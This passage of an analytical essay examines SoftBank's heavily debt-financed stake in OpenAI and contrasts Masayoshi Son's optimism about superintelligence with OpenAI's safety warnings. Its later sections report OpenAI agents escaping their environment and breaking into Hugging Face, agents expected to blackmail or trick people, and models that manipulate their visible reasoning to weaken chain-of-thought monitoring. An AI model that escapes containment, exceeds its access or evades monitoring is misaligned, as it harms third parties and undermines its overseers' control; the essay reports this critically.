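At the June 2026 shareholders' meeting, Son called talk of an AI bubble "an insult to AI" or "blasphemy against AI", depending on the translation. AsiaOne's *Talk of a bubble is 'blasphemy against AI', says SoftBank's Son* (2026) gives both translations. In July he called it "a foolish question".

In his 2026 message, Son also argued from a comparison with the early internet, when people asked whether companies like Amazon were overvalued. He wrote that anyone who could travel back in time would invest in them. But a time traveller would know which companies survived. Many investors in the 1990s were right about the internet and still lost their money because they bought the wrong companies or paid too much.

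His other argument allows for a crash. Tangermann (2026), in *Softbank CEO Who's Invested $64 Billion in OpenAI Says It's "Blasphemy"*, quotes him as saying that electronics and motorisation crashed in 1929 but then rose for a hundred years, so a correction would be "the best investment opportunity to me". He is right about the technologies, but American share prices did not regain their 1929 peak until 1954. A crash is also an opportunity only for investors who still have money to spend, and SoftBank would enter one with large debts.

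### Debt

SoftBank borrowed much of the money for its stake in OpenAI. It planned to finance the first 2025 payment with loans from Mizuho and other banks. In October 2025, it also sold its whole stake in the chipmaker Nvidia for $5.83 billion, partly to fund OpenAI. For the 2026 investment, it arranged a $40 billion bridge loan, a short-term loan that the borrower expects to replace (SoftBank Group's *Execution of Bridge Facility Agreement Primarily for the Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026)). It drew $30 billion of that loan.

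It replaced that loan with other debt. In September 2026 it decided to repay the outstanding $25.9 billion, according to SoftBank Group's *Early Repayment of Bridge Loans* (2026). In the same month it raised about $29 billion from three sources:

- a two-year loan of $11.9 billion from around 20 banks, reported in Business Standard's *Softbank Group gets upsized $11.9 billion loan in OpenAI funding push* (2026)
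- 1 trillion yen ($6.3 billion) of bonds aimed at retail investors
- $11.1 billion of high-yield bonds, the largest such corporate sale on record, which paid for the final $10 billion instalment

High-yield or "junk" bonds come from companies with credit ratings below investment grade, which have to pay more to borrow. SoftBank is paying up to 9.75%, compared with at most 5.25% on the bonds it sold in June 2021. It will owe about $1 billion a year in interest on the September bonds. A debt left to compound at 9.75% would double by 2034, when the longest bonds mature, so OpenAI shares bought with that money must also double by then for SoftBank to break even.

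Alex Clavel, who runs the SoftBank subsidiary that manages the Vision Funds, told Reuters that 9.75% was "still very reasonable" given how much OpenAI had already gained in value, according to AsiaOne. He said SoftBank was borrowing to avoid selling assets it expected to keep rising. His reasoning relies on OpenAI's valuation, but SoftBank reportedly had to cut a planned loan backed by its OpenAI shares from $10 billion to $6 billion because lenders struggled to value them (董, in *标普下调甲骨文债券评级，点名OpenAI为"信用风险"*).

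The date of ASI matters most to Son's case because of SoftBank's debt. The bank loan falls due in 2028 and the high-yield bonds between 2030 and 2034. If superintelligence arrives in 2028, as he now predicts, the profits might come in time to repay most of the debt. If the profits arrive in 2035, the horizon of his 2025 message, SoftBank will have to repay or refinance all of the debt before then.

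Credit analysts disagree about how serious the risks to SoftBank are. S&P rates the company BB+, one step below investment grade, and in July it raised the outlook from negative to stable (东方财富网's *标普将软银集团的评级展望从"负面"调整为"稳定" 维持BB+信用评级* (2026)). Its analyst Makiko Yoshimura wrote in September that Arm's strong share price had supported SoftBank's credit quality despite the delay to OpenAI's listing. That assessment depends on Arm, so it offers little support for the bet on OpenAI. Mark Chapman of the research firm CreditSights considered the risks "material" and growing, Gulf Times reported, and the cost of insuring SoftBank's debt against default rose from about 2.8% a year in June to over 4% in September.

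### Concentration and Son's record

Chapman calculated that Arm and OpenAI made up three-quarters of the value of SoftBank's assets. David Gibson, an analyst at MST Financial, told Reuters that SoftBank used to bet on many numbers at the roulette table, but "now it's red or black, either lose everything or gain everything".

SoftBank aims to keep net debt below 25% of the value of its holdings in normal times and below 35% in an emergency. If the ratio were 25%, a 38% fall in the value of its Arm and OpenAI stakes alone would raise it to 35%. SoftBank's own shares fell by that much between June and October 2026.

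The four corners do not spread the risk much either. OpenAI is the customer for Stargate, and both a customer of and an investor in SB Energy, the data-centre company that SoftBank hopes to list. OpenAI also accounts for about half of Oracle's $638 billion in contracts, and S&P named it as a key credit risk when it downgraded Oracle in July. If OpenAI could not pay for its computing power, SoftBank would lose money on its OpenAI shares and its data centres at the same time, and Arm would probably suffer too.

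OpenAI's results give SoftBank some cause for concern. OpenAI was reportedly missing its highest internal targets in spring 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *SoftBank Profit Jumps, Emboldens Masa Son to Bet More on OpenAI*, 2026), and Tangermann wrote that it was burning through cash at an alarming rate. He also cited a Bloomberg report that some SoftBank insiders thought Son was star-struck by Altman. Clavel responds to worries about SoftBank's concentration in OpenAI by saying that the company is a partner that can bring strategic value as well as financial returns. That may be true, but closer business ties also increase SoftBank's exposure to OpenAI.

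Son's admirers cite his investment in Alibaba, while his critics cite WeWork, which went bankrupt after he directed $16 billion into it. The OpenAI investment is more like the WeWork one in its size and the high private valuation he paid. SoftBank risked only $20 million on its first investment in Alibaba, which was small enough to grow several thousandfold. For SoftBank to make even a hundred times its money on OpenAI, the company would have to be worth about $50 trillion, nearly half of the world's annual output.

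But OpenAI is a far stronger business than WeWork was, and SoftBank does not need a hundredfold return. Clavel says that SoftBank's gains on OpenAI already far exceed its losses on the investments it made in 2021. Dan Baker, an analyst at Morningstar, told Reuters that the current price reflects an assumption that AI will take over a large share of the work now done by human brains, and that if it does, SoftBank's investments are likely to be very successful. That is a much weaker assumption than ASI. OpenAI could justify its valuation by automating office work profitably, without building a machine 10,000 times smarter than humans.

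## Son's view of the dangers and OpenAI's

While SoftBank was building its stake in OpenAI, Son spoke of superintelligence almost entirely as a benefit. OpenAI had been warning since 2023 that superintelligence could lead to human extinction.

### What Son has said

In his keynote at SoftBank World in October 2024, Son predicted that people's happiness would be superintelligence's greatest reward. He may have meant "reward" in its technical sense, the score an AI system is trained to increase. If so, someone has to turn happiness into a number, such as the ratings users give to answers, and a system can raise its ratings by flattering people as well as by helping them. If he meant only that the machine would enjoy making people happy, he gave no reason to expect that it would.

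In a message that SoftBank Group published in June 2025, Son wrote that AI that surpassed people but lacked empathy "could pose significant risks", but he did not believe AI was "that foolish", because humanity had created and nurtured it. By June 2026, he no longer offered that reassurance. He made harmony with human morality part of his definition of ASI, as a requirement rather than a prediction, and wrote that people would become richer, freer and happier "if ASI is used in the right way". He also called ASI "a tool, a colleague, and a partner", which raises two separate dangers, that people could misuse ASI and that ASI could have harmful aims of its own.

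Son gave his strongest warning in Kyoto on 4 October 2026, at an event alongside an international science forum. *Masayoshi Son says superintelligence in the wrong hands could be "super dangerous"* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as adding, "We don't have any more luxury of having human fight against human." He said countries had to build trust to control the threat. Bloomberg called the remark uncharacteristic and reported it in the context of recent security breaches by AI models. A Chinese account, 卜's *一向力挺AI的孙正义突然警告：超级智能可能“极其危险”*, treats those breaches as the direct trigger, but that is an inference, since its quotations from Son do not mention them. Constantin noted that the spending had not slowed. In Kyoto, Son also repeated his economic forecast for 2040.

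He sounded much less worried in the Blackstone podcast interview that appeared the same month. The host, Christine Anderson, said that even OpenAI thought the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at full speed. According to Wallstreetcn, Son replied that he did not favour slowing down and that technical progress was the solution. He said society had made rules for cars, such as stopping at red lights and not driving drunk, and would have to do the same for AI. He also said developers should build defences against cyberattacks and teach AI agents what is wrong, so that they become good-hearted as well as powerful.

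Son probably did not change his mind between the recording and the speech. Anderson's question paraphrases an essay that OpenAI published on 6 September, and nextbigwhat posted the video on 13 October, so the two were at most about a month apart. His statements are also compatible, because in Kyoto, as far as the reports show, he asked governments to trust one another but did not ask anyone to build more slowly.

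### What OpenAI has said

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI was already concerned about a race to AGI "without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing and help. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. This promise is awkward for Son because his investment case depends on OpenAI being one of the winners.

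In their May 2023 post, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever proposed an international authority for superintelligence, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could inspect the most powerful projects. They also suggested developers might agree to limit how much AI capability grows each year. That July, OpenAI wrote that it had no way to control a superintelligent system. It set up a "superalignment" team under Sutskever and Jan Leike to solve the problem within four years, and promised the team 20% of the computing power it had already secured.

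The team lasted less than a year. Both leaders left in May 2024, OpenAI dissolved the team, and Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that month that the team never received the computing power it was promised. Its planned four years would have ended in July 2027, about a year before Son now expects superintelligence.

OpenAI's main safety rules are in its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company tests models for severe risks and what safeguards they need. The April 2025 version tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, such as thousands of deaths, counts as "High" and needs safeguards before release. A model that could open up new routes counts as "Critical" and needs safeguards during development too.

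OpenAI's framework rates fully automated AI research as Critical and requires the company to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's own rules would therefore require it to stop at the point Son is looking forward to, when models design their successors without engineers. However, OpenAI may, under certain conditions, adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

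OpenAI's later proposals rely more on outsiders. In November 2025 it recommended that developers share safety principles and keep the option of slowing down near recursive self-improvement, and it warned against deploying systems that nobody can robustly control, according to a summary by Particle News. In its June 2026 policy agenda, OpenAI listed cyberattacks, biological misuse, autonomy and alignment among its concerns. It wanted Congress to require a government body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to evaluate the most capable models, and to prioritise monitoring of progress towards recursive self-improvement. That month, in a post for OpenAI, Altman and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an international organisation that could coordinate action, "including slowing frontier development when needed".

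In *An Alien Mind*, the essay behind Anderson's question, Pachocki (2026) went further, writing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers had shared safety standards. The same month, Altman backed Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Altman had sounded more relaxed in July, when he told a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity" but that this did not mean the end of the world, Fortune (2026) reported.

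### Misuse or loss of control

The phrase "in the wrong hands" suggests that the danger comes from people. Son's other line in Kyoto is harder to read that way, because if humans can no longer risk fighting each other, the opponent is presumably something else. In 卜's account, he said that powerful models were a far graver threat than conflict among people. He also said on Blackstone's podcast that society must stop AI agents from misbehaving, but he compared them with misbehaving people, who are mostly kept in check by laws and good manners. He has not described an AI that people could not stop.

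Pachocki expects the line between misuse and loss of control to blur, because an agent trained to do harm may go beyond what its operator wanted. He writes that some agents will pursue objectives of their own and get people to help them by bargaining, trickery or blackmail. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, described agents that earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

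In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI, the company Son has chosen as his key partner, escaped their intended environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Keeping superintelligence away from criminals and hostile states would be enough if misuse were the only danger, but it would not protect against a system that its rightful owner cannot control.

### Whether greater intelligence brings good values

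When Son wrote that AI was not "that foolish", he implied that a superintelligence without empathy would be making a mistake. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued otherwise in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Making a chess program stronger makes it better at winning, but no more likely to let a child win. Likewise, a machine could understand perfectly what people value and use that knowledge to manipulate them, as good con artists already do.

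Some philosophers reject the thesis. They argue that if there are objective moral truths, and nobody can fully grasp them without wanting to act on them, then a sufficiently intelligent machine would be good. Both assumptions are controversial, and the con artist is evidence against the second, at least for human levels of understanding.

Son has a better reply, which is compatible with the thesis. Bostrom's claim is about which minds are possible, not which ones companies will build. Developers train their systems on an enormous amount of human writing and then correct them, so the systems they build might all be among the small share of possible minds that are humanlike. That is a reasonable way to read Son's remark that humanity "nurtured" AI.

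OpenAI relies on this idea too. Pachocki describes two main methods of alignment training. One builds on the good behaviour that models can learn from human text, but enough further training on very hard objectives can teach a model to bend its good-sounding thoughts to suit the goal. The other rewards good behaviour while the model learns to achieve goals, but it depends on which situations the training covered. In the Hugging Face break-in, Pachocki writes, the agents respected a limit on manipulating people but crossed others. Some of their training had carried over to a new situation, as Son would hope, but their skill at breaking into computers had not given them the judgement to leave Hugging Face alone.

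Pachocki also reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That fits Son's view that smarter systems will behave better, but Pachocki credits years of work for the improvement, not intelligence itself, and he warns that alignment may not keep ahead of capability. OpenAI's main way to verify good behaviour is to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. This method is becoming less reliable, partly because newer models are better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing anything down.

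Another possible defence of Son's optimism, that a clever machine would cooperate with people because cooperation pays, depends on the machine needing people. But Son has compared people beside a superintelligence to goldfish. People do not need goldfish or cooperate with them, and many owners who are fond of their goldfish still keep them confined.

Son no longer seems to rely on intelligence alone to give AI good values. He told Blackstone's podcast that developers must teach agents right from wrong, which would be unnecessary if good values came with intelligence. He has moved close to OpenAI's position, though he seems far more confident that the teaching will work.

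### Who must act, and how fast

Son and OpenAI both want countries to cooperate, but Son has not explained what they should agree on. OpenAI's Pachocki wants governments to turn voluntary commitments like the Preparedness Framework into mandatory standards for continued development. Outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies would enforce these standards.

OpenAI's proposals also have critics. The Institute for Security and Technology pointed out that the June framework would write state laws, including California's, into federal law and then override the states. In April 2026, OpenAI published ideas, such as public wealth funds and shorter working weeks, for handling the economic effects of superintelligence. Fortune (2026) reported that critics saw these ideas as a cover for "regulatory nihilism".

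Trust between countries is also harder to build when everybody is going as fast as possible. The Trump administration argues against a pause on the grounds that "the Chinese won't pause", in the Treasury's words, quoted by Axios. Governments could still cooperate to keep dangerous models away from terrorists, because even competitors gain from that. An agreement on pace needs much more trust, because whoever cheats gets ahead. Son's appeal in Kyoto would therefore be most useful for an agreement on pace, which he opposes.

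His comparison with cars does not support going full speed either. He mentioned red lights and drunk driving but not speed limits. Traffic rules also developed slowly, in response to many crashes that each killed a few people. The United States had no federal safety standards for cars until the 1960s, more than half a century after the Model T, while Son expects superintelligence in 2028.

David Robinson, who led the drafting of the Preparedness Framework, resigned from OpenAI and argued in The Atlantic that its habit of releasing systems and fixing them after accidents cannot cope with the larger risks now coming, according to 报刊文摘's *孙正义突然警告：超级智能可能“极其危险”* (2026). He also doubted that current tests can detect what a model really intends.

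Son's claim that progress provides the solutions is stronger than his analogy, and Pachocki partly agrees with it. Pachocki writes that OpenAI's advances in alignment have been closely tied to general progress. For example, chain-of-thought monitoring became possible only when models began to reason in words. He also thinks the best argument for quickly training much smarter models is that people will need them to defend against other AI, which is close to what Son said on Blackstone's podcast.

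Son and OpenAI disagree about whether safety will keep up with AI progress. Faster progress makes people safer only if it improves defences more than it increases dangers. Son has not answered Pachocki's reason for doubting that it will, which is that current training methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than ones that are hard to quantify. For example, checking whether an agent has broken into a computer is much easier than checking whether it is honest, or would still behave well if it thought nobody was watching.

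### OpenAI's conduct

OpenAI slowed down after the July break-in, pausing some reinforcement-learning work, in which models learn by trial and reward, while it strengthened security, testing and monitoring, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. It has also published data on how much AI is speeding up its research, and plans to keep publishing it even if no law requires it.

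OpenAI is still working towards the capability that worries it most. It writes that nobody should pursue fully autonomous recursive self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely", while Pachocki writes that the company directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier. OpenAI says people will supervise its automated researchers. This is different from full autonomy, but how different depends on how much people still decide. Fortune (2026) describes the automated researcher planned for March 2028 as one that could set its own research questions with less human input. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* describes OpenAI's call for a body that could slow development as somewhat awkward beside that goal.

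California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). OpenAI has called the incident a "warning shot".

In October, OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust", saying they had broken rules on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and answered that talking to METR was the job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns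 or speaking out". Outsiders cannot verify that without seeing the messages. The researchers also fear that the dismissals have discouraged open disagreement. That fear matters even if OpenAI is right about the rules, because the company needs staff who will report problems.

### Whether Son influences OpenAI's safety decisions

There is no public evidence that Son's views have changed any of OpenAI's safety decisions. The most visible ones went against his preferences. OpenAI paused some training, its chief scientist called for slowdowns that Son rejects, and Altman, on safety grounds, ruled out the 2026 listing that SoftBank wanted. Son has no known formal power to overrule such decisions, though he could influence them privately, particularly through his relationship with Altman.

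The effect of Son's money is clearer than the effect of his opinions. Pachocki writes that growing computing power is the main driver of machine intelligence, and SoftBank's $64.6 billion has helped OpenAI pay for it, which would be true however cautious Son was. SoftBank also has large debts due from 2028, so a long slowdown at OpenAI could cost it a great deal. The pause after July covered only part of OpenAI's work, and it is unclear whether the company would keep to a much longer pause if its investors objected.
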